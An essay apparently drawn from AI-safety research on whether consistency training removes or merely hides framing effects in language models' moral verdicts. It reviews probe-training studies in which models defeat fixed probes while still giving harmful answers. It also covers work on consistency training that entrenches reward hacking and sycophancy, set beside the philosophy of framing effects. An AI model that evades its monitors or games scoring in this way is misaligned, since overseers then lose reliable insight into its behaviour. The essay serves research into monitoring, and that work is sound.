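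The post compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works fairly well, but offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a phrase in French works badly, because people who don't speak French will look up the translation.

Training on the gap might also make more of the models grounded, perhaps 600 of the 1,000. That would be a success, but the gap would be small whether or not it happened, so to detect it the developer would need a measurement that wasn't used in training.

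### What a small distance after ACT leaves open

ACT's loss covers little more than the final question of a dilemma, so the frame could still affect the model's activations while it processes the story or writes the answer.

Irpan and colleagues mention the second possibility. Even with clean activations patched in throughout the prompt, Gemma 2 2B failed on 14% of the questions. They attribute this either to ordinary factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion again while writing its response, after the patching had stopped.

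ACT also weakens one of the causal tests. Irpan and colleagues describe ACT as building activation patching into the model's weights. If the training succeeds, the activations at the final question are nearly the same for both tellings, so swapping them will change almost nothing, even if the model still takes the frame from the story's tokens. After ACT, a researcher should therefore intervene on the story's tokens or on the answer's tokens as the model writes them.

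### Training against a memorisation probe

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* tests what remains readable after training against a probe. It studies memorised text, which is very different from moral framing, but its method is similar to how a developer would train on the frame gap.

The study's probes distinguish texts that a model has memorised, such as a software licence, from paraphrases that it hasn't. The researchers fit each probe on all but one pair of texts and test it on the remaining pair. They then train the model to shrink the difference between memorised and paraphrased texts along the probe's direction, at the last token only, and refit the probe as the model changes. Afterwards they fit new probes at every layer.

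| Model | Layers that training covered | Lowest reading afterwards | Highest reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | All | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-70M | All | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The readings are probe accuracies, with any accuracy below 50% subtracted from 100%, because anyone can reverse a probe that is usually wrong. An accuracy of 20% therefore counts as 0.80, and the lowest possible reading is 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the layer with the lowest reading would conclude that training had erased the signal.

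The high readings are weaker evidence of a surviving signal than they appear. In Mistral, readings at the five trained layers fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714, and the 0.88 comes from a layer that training never targeted. This is a good reason to leave some layers out of training. But the test used only five pairs of texts, and even before training, a probe could tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart about 80% of the time in the middle layers, so part of the 0.88 may be unrelated to memorisation. In Pythia, 0.86 is within the range of chance, because 5% of the readings exceeded 0.929 when the researchers shuffled the labels and took the best of several layers.

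In the small network, the high reading comes from a probe that was right only 18.9% of the time. The study concludes that training reversed the signal without removing it, but the leave-one-out test could produce this result by itself. Suppose the memorised text's score minus its paraphrase's score is +2, −1 and −1 in three pairs, so that training has brought the average difference to zero. If we leave out the first pair, the other two average −1, so the probe learns that memorised texts score lower and misclassifies the first pair. If we leave out either of the others, the remaining two average +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. Its accuracy is 0%, which the correction turns into 1.0, although the memorised texts have nothing in common. This could have happened here if the researchers tested on the texts they had trained on, as seems likely. Testing on new texts would avoid the problem.

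A comparison between token positions is more convincing evidence that training mainly changed what it measured, because the model and the kind of probe stay the same and only the training changes. After training on Pythia's last token, a new linear probe that averaged over all tokens still read 0.914 to 0.955 in layers 3 to 5. When training targeted that average instead, the readings fell to between 0.548 and 0.568. Even then, the best non-linear classifier reached 0.702 to 0.789 in those layers, and the reading at the last layer was back up at 0.929.

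The study also penalised the squared distance between whole activations, which is the closest match to ACT. In Pythia, this lowered the highest reading only from 0.955 to 0.935. A penalty of this kind lowered it from 1.000 to 0.694 in the small network, so such a loss can remove much more than it did in Pythia.

### Fixed and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to be less harmful or more honest using probes as the only signal. At each step, the model writes answers, probes score the activations behind them, and training pushes the scores towards the harmless or honest side. A penalty limits how far the model drifts on ordinary requests. The researchers either kept the probes fixed or kept training them as the model changed, and compared single linear probes with groups of 16 non-linear ones.

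The harmfulness experiments used a Mistral model without safety training and a Llama model that the researchers had modified so that it no longer refused requests. The next table shows how harmful the models' answers to harmful requests were, from 0 to 1. It also shows how well a new linear probe could then distinguish harmful from harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and training probe | Harmfulness before | After, fixed probe | After, updated probe | New probe after fixed | New probe after updated |
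|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama, linear | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, non-linear | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With fixed probes, the training loss reached zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted to the side of the boundary that the probe classed as harmless. The two groups were still separate, so a new probe could tell them apart.

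With updated probes, the behaviour also changed. In the honesty experiment, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and 0.70 with non-linear ones. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly. Linear and non-linear probes gave broadly similar results when handled the same way, so updating the probes mattered more than their type.

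The researchers see the new probes' accuracy as encouraging because auditors can still monitor the trained models. But the probes do about equally well on the models that stayed harmful and on those that improved, so their accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers tested the probes on labelled answers from a dataset, which shows whether a model can recognise harmful text, not whether it tends to write it. A new frame probe trained after consistency training would have the same limitation.

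The results also suggest a risk in training a model to reduce the frame gap along the judgment direction. That direction works like a fixed probe unless training changes the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". In Gemma, certain directions carry the frame's influence at layer 20. Training could reduce the gap at layer 25 by keeping the influence in those directions for a few more layers, but the verdict would still depend on the frame.

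### When probes survive training

A probe can still work after a model has been trained on it. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-1B in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, using three sets of probes: those used in training, those held out of training, and new ones fitted afterwards. In their main experiment, the model wrote several answers to each comment. They used a probe or a text classifier to pick the least and most toxic answers, then trained the model with DPO to prefer the least toxic.

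| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers (23% before) | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes detected toxicity best after training that had used them, and worst after training that had used only the text. This is possibly because the probes only ranked finished answers. DPO did not directly minimize the probe's score, so the model had less opportunity to learn how to lower it without changing its answers. When Wehner and Fritz added the score to a loss, the training probes became slightly less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.942 to 0.958 compared with 0.974. These results all come from a single noisy run of each method.

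The probes also read activations averaged over the model's answer, so they may be detecting toxic words the model has already written. They can't show whether the model still leans towards a toxic reply when it gives a polite one. The same question arises for a model that has learned to give the same verdict in every frame.

The text-classifier result is a reason for caution about held-out measures in general. A probe can become less accurate even if nobody trained against it, so a low reading might mean that the frame effect is gone or that the probe has stopped working. Ordinary further training seems to do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests from four families of base models on later versions of those models. The probes stayed about as accurate, although the direction for harmfulness had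 turned by up to 35 degrees. If an old probe for the leaning fails after consistency training but not after other further training, the consistency training has probably changed how the model represents the leaning.

### What to keep out of training

A developer who wants to know whether consistency training worked has to reserve some measurements before it starts. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on misalignment detectors, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that what we leave out determines what we can still measure. For moral framing, the reserve should include:

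- **Layers.** The reserved layers should form a block. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so layer 25 will look fine if training covered layers 24 and 26. The block should also include layers where the untrained model showed a clear frame gap.
- **Positions.** If training covers the final question, the test should cover the story and the answer.
- **Types of measurement.** ACT, MLPCT and AttCT each lowered the other two methods' losses in Gautam and colleagues' study, so their losses are poor checks on one another. A leaning probe fitted on a single frame, or a non-linear probe, is more likely to detect something that ACT missed.
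- **Dilemmas and frames.** The test needs stories that training never used, and at least one kind of frame that it never varied, such as the narrator.

After training, the researcher should apply both the old leaning probe and a new one, in case the frame effect has moved to another direction. For each probe, the researcher should compare the scores for the two tellings of a dilemma instead of using a fixed cut-off. A shift that changes both scores equally, like the one that made the fixed harmfulness probes fail, leaves their difference unchanged.

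Reserved measurements can become less informative with repeated use. If the developer discards a model that fails and trains another from scratch, a later pass is still informative. In the example with 1,000 models, about one in five or six passes, and half of those that pass are grounded. But if the developer keeps adjusting the learning rate, the layers and the data until the held-out gap is small, those adjustments partly optimize the model for the held-out measurement. The final check therefore needs dilemmas and measurements that played no part in those decisions.

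Even a held-out frame gap can miss an effect, so the last step is a causal test, such as removing the frame information from the story's tokens or restoring the untrained upper layers.

### The case for training on activations anyway

None of this shows that training on activations fails. In the toy model, ACT favors the ignoring network over the cancelling one, whereas BCT favors neither. Training against updated probes changed what models wrote as well as the probes' readings. ACT's effect can also extend beyond the tokens in its loss. Irpan and colleagues expected ACT to work less well on jailbreaks that add text to the end of a prompt, because the original and modified prompts share few final tokens, but it still reduced these jailbreaks.

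The improvements may be superficial. After training against updated non-linear probes, the Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.09. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised it to 0.83, while the standard safety-tuned Llama's score barely changed (0.11 to 0.12). The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuning overrode a small adjustment to a model that was still harmful. Much of the original improvement also came from the model producing garbled text or misreading the request, for example as a question about cooking. A model could similarly close the frame gap in a moral dilemma by losing track of the story, so the held-out tests should also measure the dilemma gap.

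To test whether training on internal measurements removes the frame effect, a developer could split the measurements into two sets and train one copy of the model on each. If the training works, each copy should also improve on the set it wasn't trained on, and there should be nothing left for the causal test to restore. If each copy improves only on its own set, the training has mostly moved the effect somewhere the loss doesn't measure.

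Training may work about as well with activations left out of the loss. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT alone and 6.6% after BCT and ACT together, possibly because BCT dominated the combined loss. If the same holds for moral framing, a developer could train on outputs alone and reserve all internal measurements for checking the result.

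## What internal agreement says about trusting the judgment

Even if a developer can use the reserved measurements and the causal tests to show that a model's agreement across frames is grounded, it is still unclear how much more anyone should trust the model's verdicts. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people, whose moral judgments also change with the wording.

### Framing as a reason for distrust

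In one version of the trolley problem, people are more willing to divert the trolley when the question describes this as saving five workmen than when it describes it as killing one. Both descriptions make clear that five people will live and one will die. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong built an argument on results like this in 2008. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets it out in five steps, which in simpler words are:

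1. If our moral intuitions are unreliable in some circumstances, and we ought to know this, they need support from other beliefs before we are justified in holding them.
2. Intuitions that change with the framing are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing changes moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So our intuitions in those circumstances need support from other beliefs.

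The argument is against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting inference. Someone who would approve of diverting the trolley under one wording and condemn it under the other must be wrong in one of the two cases, even if nobody can say which.

The conclusion needs adjusting for language models. A person who takes moral advice from a chatbot already infers that its verdict is right from the belief that it judges well. Framing effects weaken that inference, because a verdict that would have been reversed by rewording the question is poor evidence about the case.

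### How much framing is too much

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and disputes the second. Hardly any belief comes from a perfectly reliable process, so she argues that framing undermines trust in moral judgments only if it changes them often enough. She estimates how often it does from the difference between groups who saw different frames. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among people who first read a version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. By her method, the order determined 22% of these judgments and left 78% unchanged.

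Across the significant framing effects that Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of 80% of judgments did not change. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much error was a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton concludes that he hasn't shown moral intuitions to be unreliable enough for his argument, though she admits that she doesn't have a very strong sense of where the limit lies.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between groups doesn't measure how likely a given person's judgment is to change. The 22 points are a net figure. If 34% of people would switch in one direction and 12% in the other, the groups would still differ by 22 points, but 46% of people would have switched. Framing can push a language model in both directions too, as in the Gemma study, where some sympathetic tellings backfired.

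A judgment that stays the same across frames can still be wrong. Suppose a model reverses its verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions when the frame changes, and both frames are equally common. Half of its verdicts on those questions are wrong, or 10% of all verdicts. Its verdicts on the other 80% could all be right or all be wrong, so its total error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For a model whose verdicts never change, the range is 0% to 100%.

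McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They looked only at valence framing, which describes the same outcomes positively or negatively, such as lives saved or lives lost. In studies that showed each frame to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If opinion would otherwise be evenly divided, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% of people favor an option under one frame and 40% under the other. With an effect of 0.22, the figures are about 55% and 45%.

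These estimates are no larger than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, although McDonald and colleagues present theirs as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. The two reviews also cover different material. About 85% of the effects in the meta-analysis come from versions of one problem, a choice between a safe and a risky programme against a deadly disease. Demaree-Cotton left out the original version because it requires a choice, not a moral evaluation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much error is tolerable, which McDonald and colleagues say depends on what is at stake.

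Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing groups can't show how much framing affects people's judgments, and they tested the same people under different frames. A person may remember the first frame when reading the second, but a language model can judge each version of a case in a fresh conversation. We can therefore count how often its judgment reverses, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did.

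### Expertise and stable principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, though philosophers should be good at applying general principles. The order also influenced which principles the philosophers accepted. This matters if moral judgments need support from other beliefs, because general principles are an obvious place to look for that support.

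In the Switch case, diverting a runaway boxcar saves five people and kills one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path. According to the doctrine of double effect, these cases differ because harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suspects that some philosophers chose the principle afterwards to justify judgments that the order had already influenced. A principle chosen this way can't independently support those judgments.

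The effect on principles has not held up well. In a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% accepted it after seeing Push or a similar case first. The study did find a different influence on principles. Of the philosophers who had read about a direct push, 22% said that harming someone face to face was better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had read about a trapdoor.

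The order and framing effects on particular cases did hold up. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. In the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options described deaths, but only 32% did when the options described lives saved. The researchers asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and framing affected their answers no less. Philosophers who claimed expertise or settled views on the problems were no more resistant to the effects.

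Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that a wish to be consistent helps cause the order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may, for consistency, also condemn flipping the switch, so the two answers agree because of which case came first. BCT similarly uses the model's answer to one version of a prompt as the standard for its answers to the others.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether philosophers would revise their views if someone told them about the order effect. Schwitzgebel replied that this might make their views more stable without bringing them closer to the moral truth. Consistency training could do the same to a language model's moral judgments.

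### What each kind of agreement does for trust

Demaree-Cotton counts a judgment as determined by the frame if changing only the frame would have changed the judgment. By this test, a model that successfully cancels the frame's influence does as well as one that ignores the frame. This view has some merit, since a judge who knows that tears sway her can correct for it and may end up as reliable as a colleague who never notices them.

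Suppression removes the sign that a model's judgment is unreliable without fixing the cause. Before training, a user who rewords a question and gets the opposite verdict knows to be careful, but after training the user sees only agreement. That agreement supports trust only for the kinds of framing on which someone has tested the correction.

Grounded agreement makes the third step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument false for the cases and frames that the tests cover, which removes this one reason to distrust the model's judgment. But the model can still misread the facts, leave out a consideration or give one the wrong weight.

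Suppose only two considerations matter in the servant's story, the girl's survival and the servant's inability to consent. One model gives them weights of +2 and −3, so it scores the household's act at −1 and condemns it. Another gives them +3 and −2, so it scores the act at +1 and approves. Neither model gives the frame any weight, and both respond when the facts change. Each model's agreement across frames is equally grounded, yet the two models contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. To choose between them, we would have to argue about how much consent matters.

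Training can also make a wavering verdict consistently wrong. If 20 of 100 verdicts reverse with the frame, those 20 cases contribute an average of 10 errors. Training could make the model perfectly consistent by making it right in all 20 cases, which would remove the 10 errors, or wrong in all 20, which would add 10 more.

### Consistency training can strengthen an error

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested which way consistency training pushes models that already misbehave. They built 108 such models by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults:

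- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour more broadly
- spurious correlations, in which the model relies on a misleading cue, such as the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review
- sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem

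They then applied seven methods. Two were BCT and ACT, and the other five trained the model on new answers it had generated. One of these five kept the answer in which the model was most confident, and another kept answers that agreed across formats.

| Fault | Runs in which training reduced it | Average change after ACT (percentage points) | Average change after BCT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
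| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Training generally reduced the first two faults but increased sycophancy, though the increase after BCT was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani point out that their own models were already sycophantic before this training and often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound. But Africa and Mani's printed example of a clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with, so it is hard to see how an answer to it could be sycophantic.

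#### The condition for amplification

Africa and Mani derive a condition for methods that generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence. Let

η(s) = probability that an answer with score s shows the fault

If η rises with the score, choosing the best of several answers makes the fault more common, and choosing from more answers makes it more common still. If η falls with the score, the fault becomes rarer.

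For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. The fault appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones, so a single answer has a 40% chance of showing it. The best of three answers has a high score seven times out of eight, so choosing it raises the chance of the fault to 55%. If the fault instead appeared in 20% of the high-scoring answers and 60% of the low-scoring ones, choosing the best of three would lower the chance to 25%.

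In the experiments, however, η was mostly flat, meaning the fault was about as common among high-scoring answers as among low-scoring ones. On reward hacking, training on a single answer with no selection worked about as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effects to a shift in the kind of text the models trained on. Sycophancy may be an exception, since it didn't increase when models trained on their own answers without selection or revision, but rose by 7.8 points when they revised their drafts first. Africa and Mani say a complete causal explanation is still missing.

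They also suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. They measured this by comparing a small model's answers with a large one's, which doesn't show how stable either fault is when the wording changes. The effect also depended on the model's earlier training. Among Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained versions but hardly changed it in the chatbot versions.

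#### A stable error can be grounded

None of the four faults is a moral verdict, and sycophancy would not count as grounded, because a user's opinion isn't a fact about the case. But a moral error can be at least as stable as these faults. Suppose a model overrates what servants owe to their employers. It will give the servant's duty too much weight whether the case is told warmly or coldly, and whether or not it reasons before answering. The same considerations determine the verdict each time, which is all that grounded agreement requires. There would be no disagreement for consistency training to correct, and if the suggestion about stable faults is right, the training could make the error harder to remove.

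### When the wording should matter

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument assumes that the two frames are equivalent. Several critics, including Sher and McKenzie, doubt this. According to McDonald and colleagues, they argue that logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. Mandel suggests, for instance, that people may read "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as "at least 200". It would then be reasonable to prefer the safe programme in one frame and the risky one in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the same wording had a different effect when it came second, and experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

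The objection is stronger for stories that people tell a chatbot, because people choose their words partly based on facts they leave out. Suppose half of all servants in such stories acted willingly. When the servant was willing, 80% of narrators call him loyal and 20% exploited. When he was not, 40% call him loyal and 60% exploited. The chance that he was willing is then 67% if the narrator calls him loyal and 25% if the narrator calls him exploited. A model that ignored the choice of word would be ignoring evidence about consent.

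In an experiment, the researchers write both tellings of the same case, so the wording isn't evidence of whether the servant was willing, but the model has no information about how the tellings were written. What looks like a framing effect may be a habit of inference that serves users well. We can test this by stating in both tellings that the servant was willing. If the model was inferring whether he was willing from the wording, the difference between its verdicts should disappear. Any difference that remains needs another explanation.

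A change of viewpoint is harder to classify. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked people about a case in which shooting one person would save others. When the question was about "you", 19% of non-philosophers said the agent was obliged to shoot, compared with 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong considers this difference in wording morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, which is a problem for her argument because extra knowledge of the same kind might be expected to move both the same way. If she is still right in principle, some verdicts that changed with the point of view in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study may not have been mistakes.

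The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends another kind of frame-dependence, in which a frame brings out a real reason that another frame leaves in the background. The reader learns no new fact but sees why a known fact matters. Suppose the sympathetic telling brings out the girl's rescue, worth +2, and the condemning telling brings out the lack of consent, worth −3. An untrained model that considers only what each telling brings out scores the act at +2 and −3. A developer could make it consistent in two ways:

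| After training | Sympathetic telling | Condemning telling | Both tellings, if the girl was never in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both reasons | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Weighs only the lack of consent | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Both trained models condemn the act in every telling, and the agreement of both is grounded, but the second became consistent by losing a moral consideration. Changing whether the girl was in danger would reveal this loss, because only the first model responds to that change. Both models would respond by 3 points to a change in whether the servant consented, so that test would miss the loss. To find out whether training has erased moral sensitivity, an auditor should therefore change the facts that each frame emphasised, including the frame whose verdict did not prevail.

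### Who can use the evidence

The tests in the earlier sections mostly need access to a model's weights, which few users have, so it would be convenient if the model could report on itself. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model describe how its safety behaviour has changed. They ran 213 fine-tuned models and their original models on 1,523 test prompts, had another language model score how harmful the answers were, and turned the differences into descriptions for the modules to learn. The modules also worked to some extent on models and types of harm not seen in training. They propose such self-reports as a low-effort first check before a full evaluation, and cite earlier work that found models' ability to report on their own activations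 is inconsistent.

The same approach would not tell grounded agreement from suppressed variation. The descriptions come from differences in the models' answers, and those are the same whether a model ignores how a case is told or registers the telling and cancels its effect. To teach a module the difference, researchers would need many models that causal tests had already sorted into the two groups. A model's statement that it now judges every telling by the same considerations should therefore be checked independently, preferably with an intervention that wasn't used to train the report.

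An outside test has a different weakness, because the tester first has to decide which features of a story are irrelevant. McDonald and colleagues accept that psychology can show moral judgments to be unreliable only with respect to factors that both sides agree are irrelevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton disagree about whether changing "you" to "Jim" is irrelevant. If they audited a model whose verdicts changed with that wording, he would report a defect and she might not, even though they had examined the same activations. Testers' views about relevance may also depend on which examples they read first, as the studies of philosophers suggest. An audit would be more useful if the testers published their list of irrelevant features in advance, with the moral reasons for each choice. Readers who reject an item could then leave out the results that depend on it.
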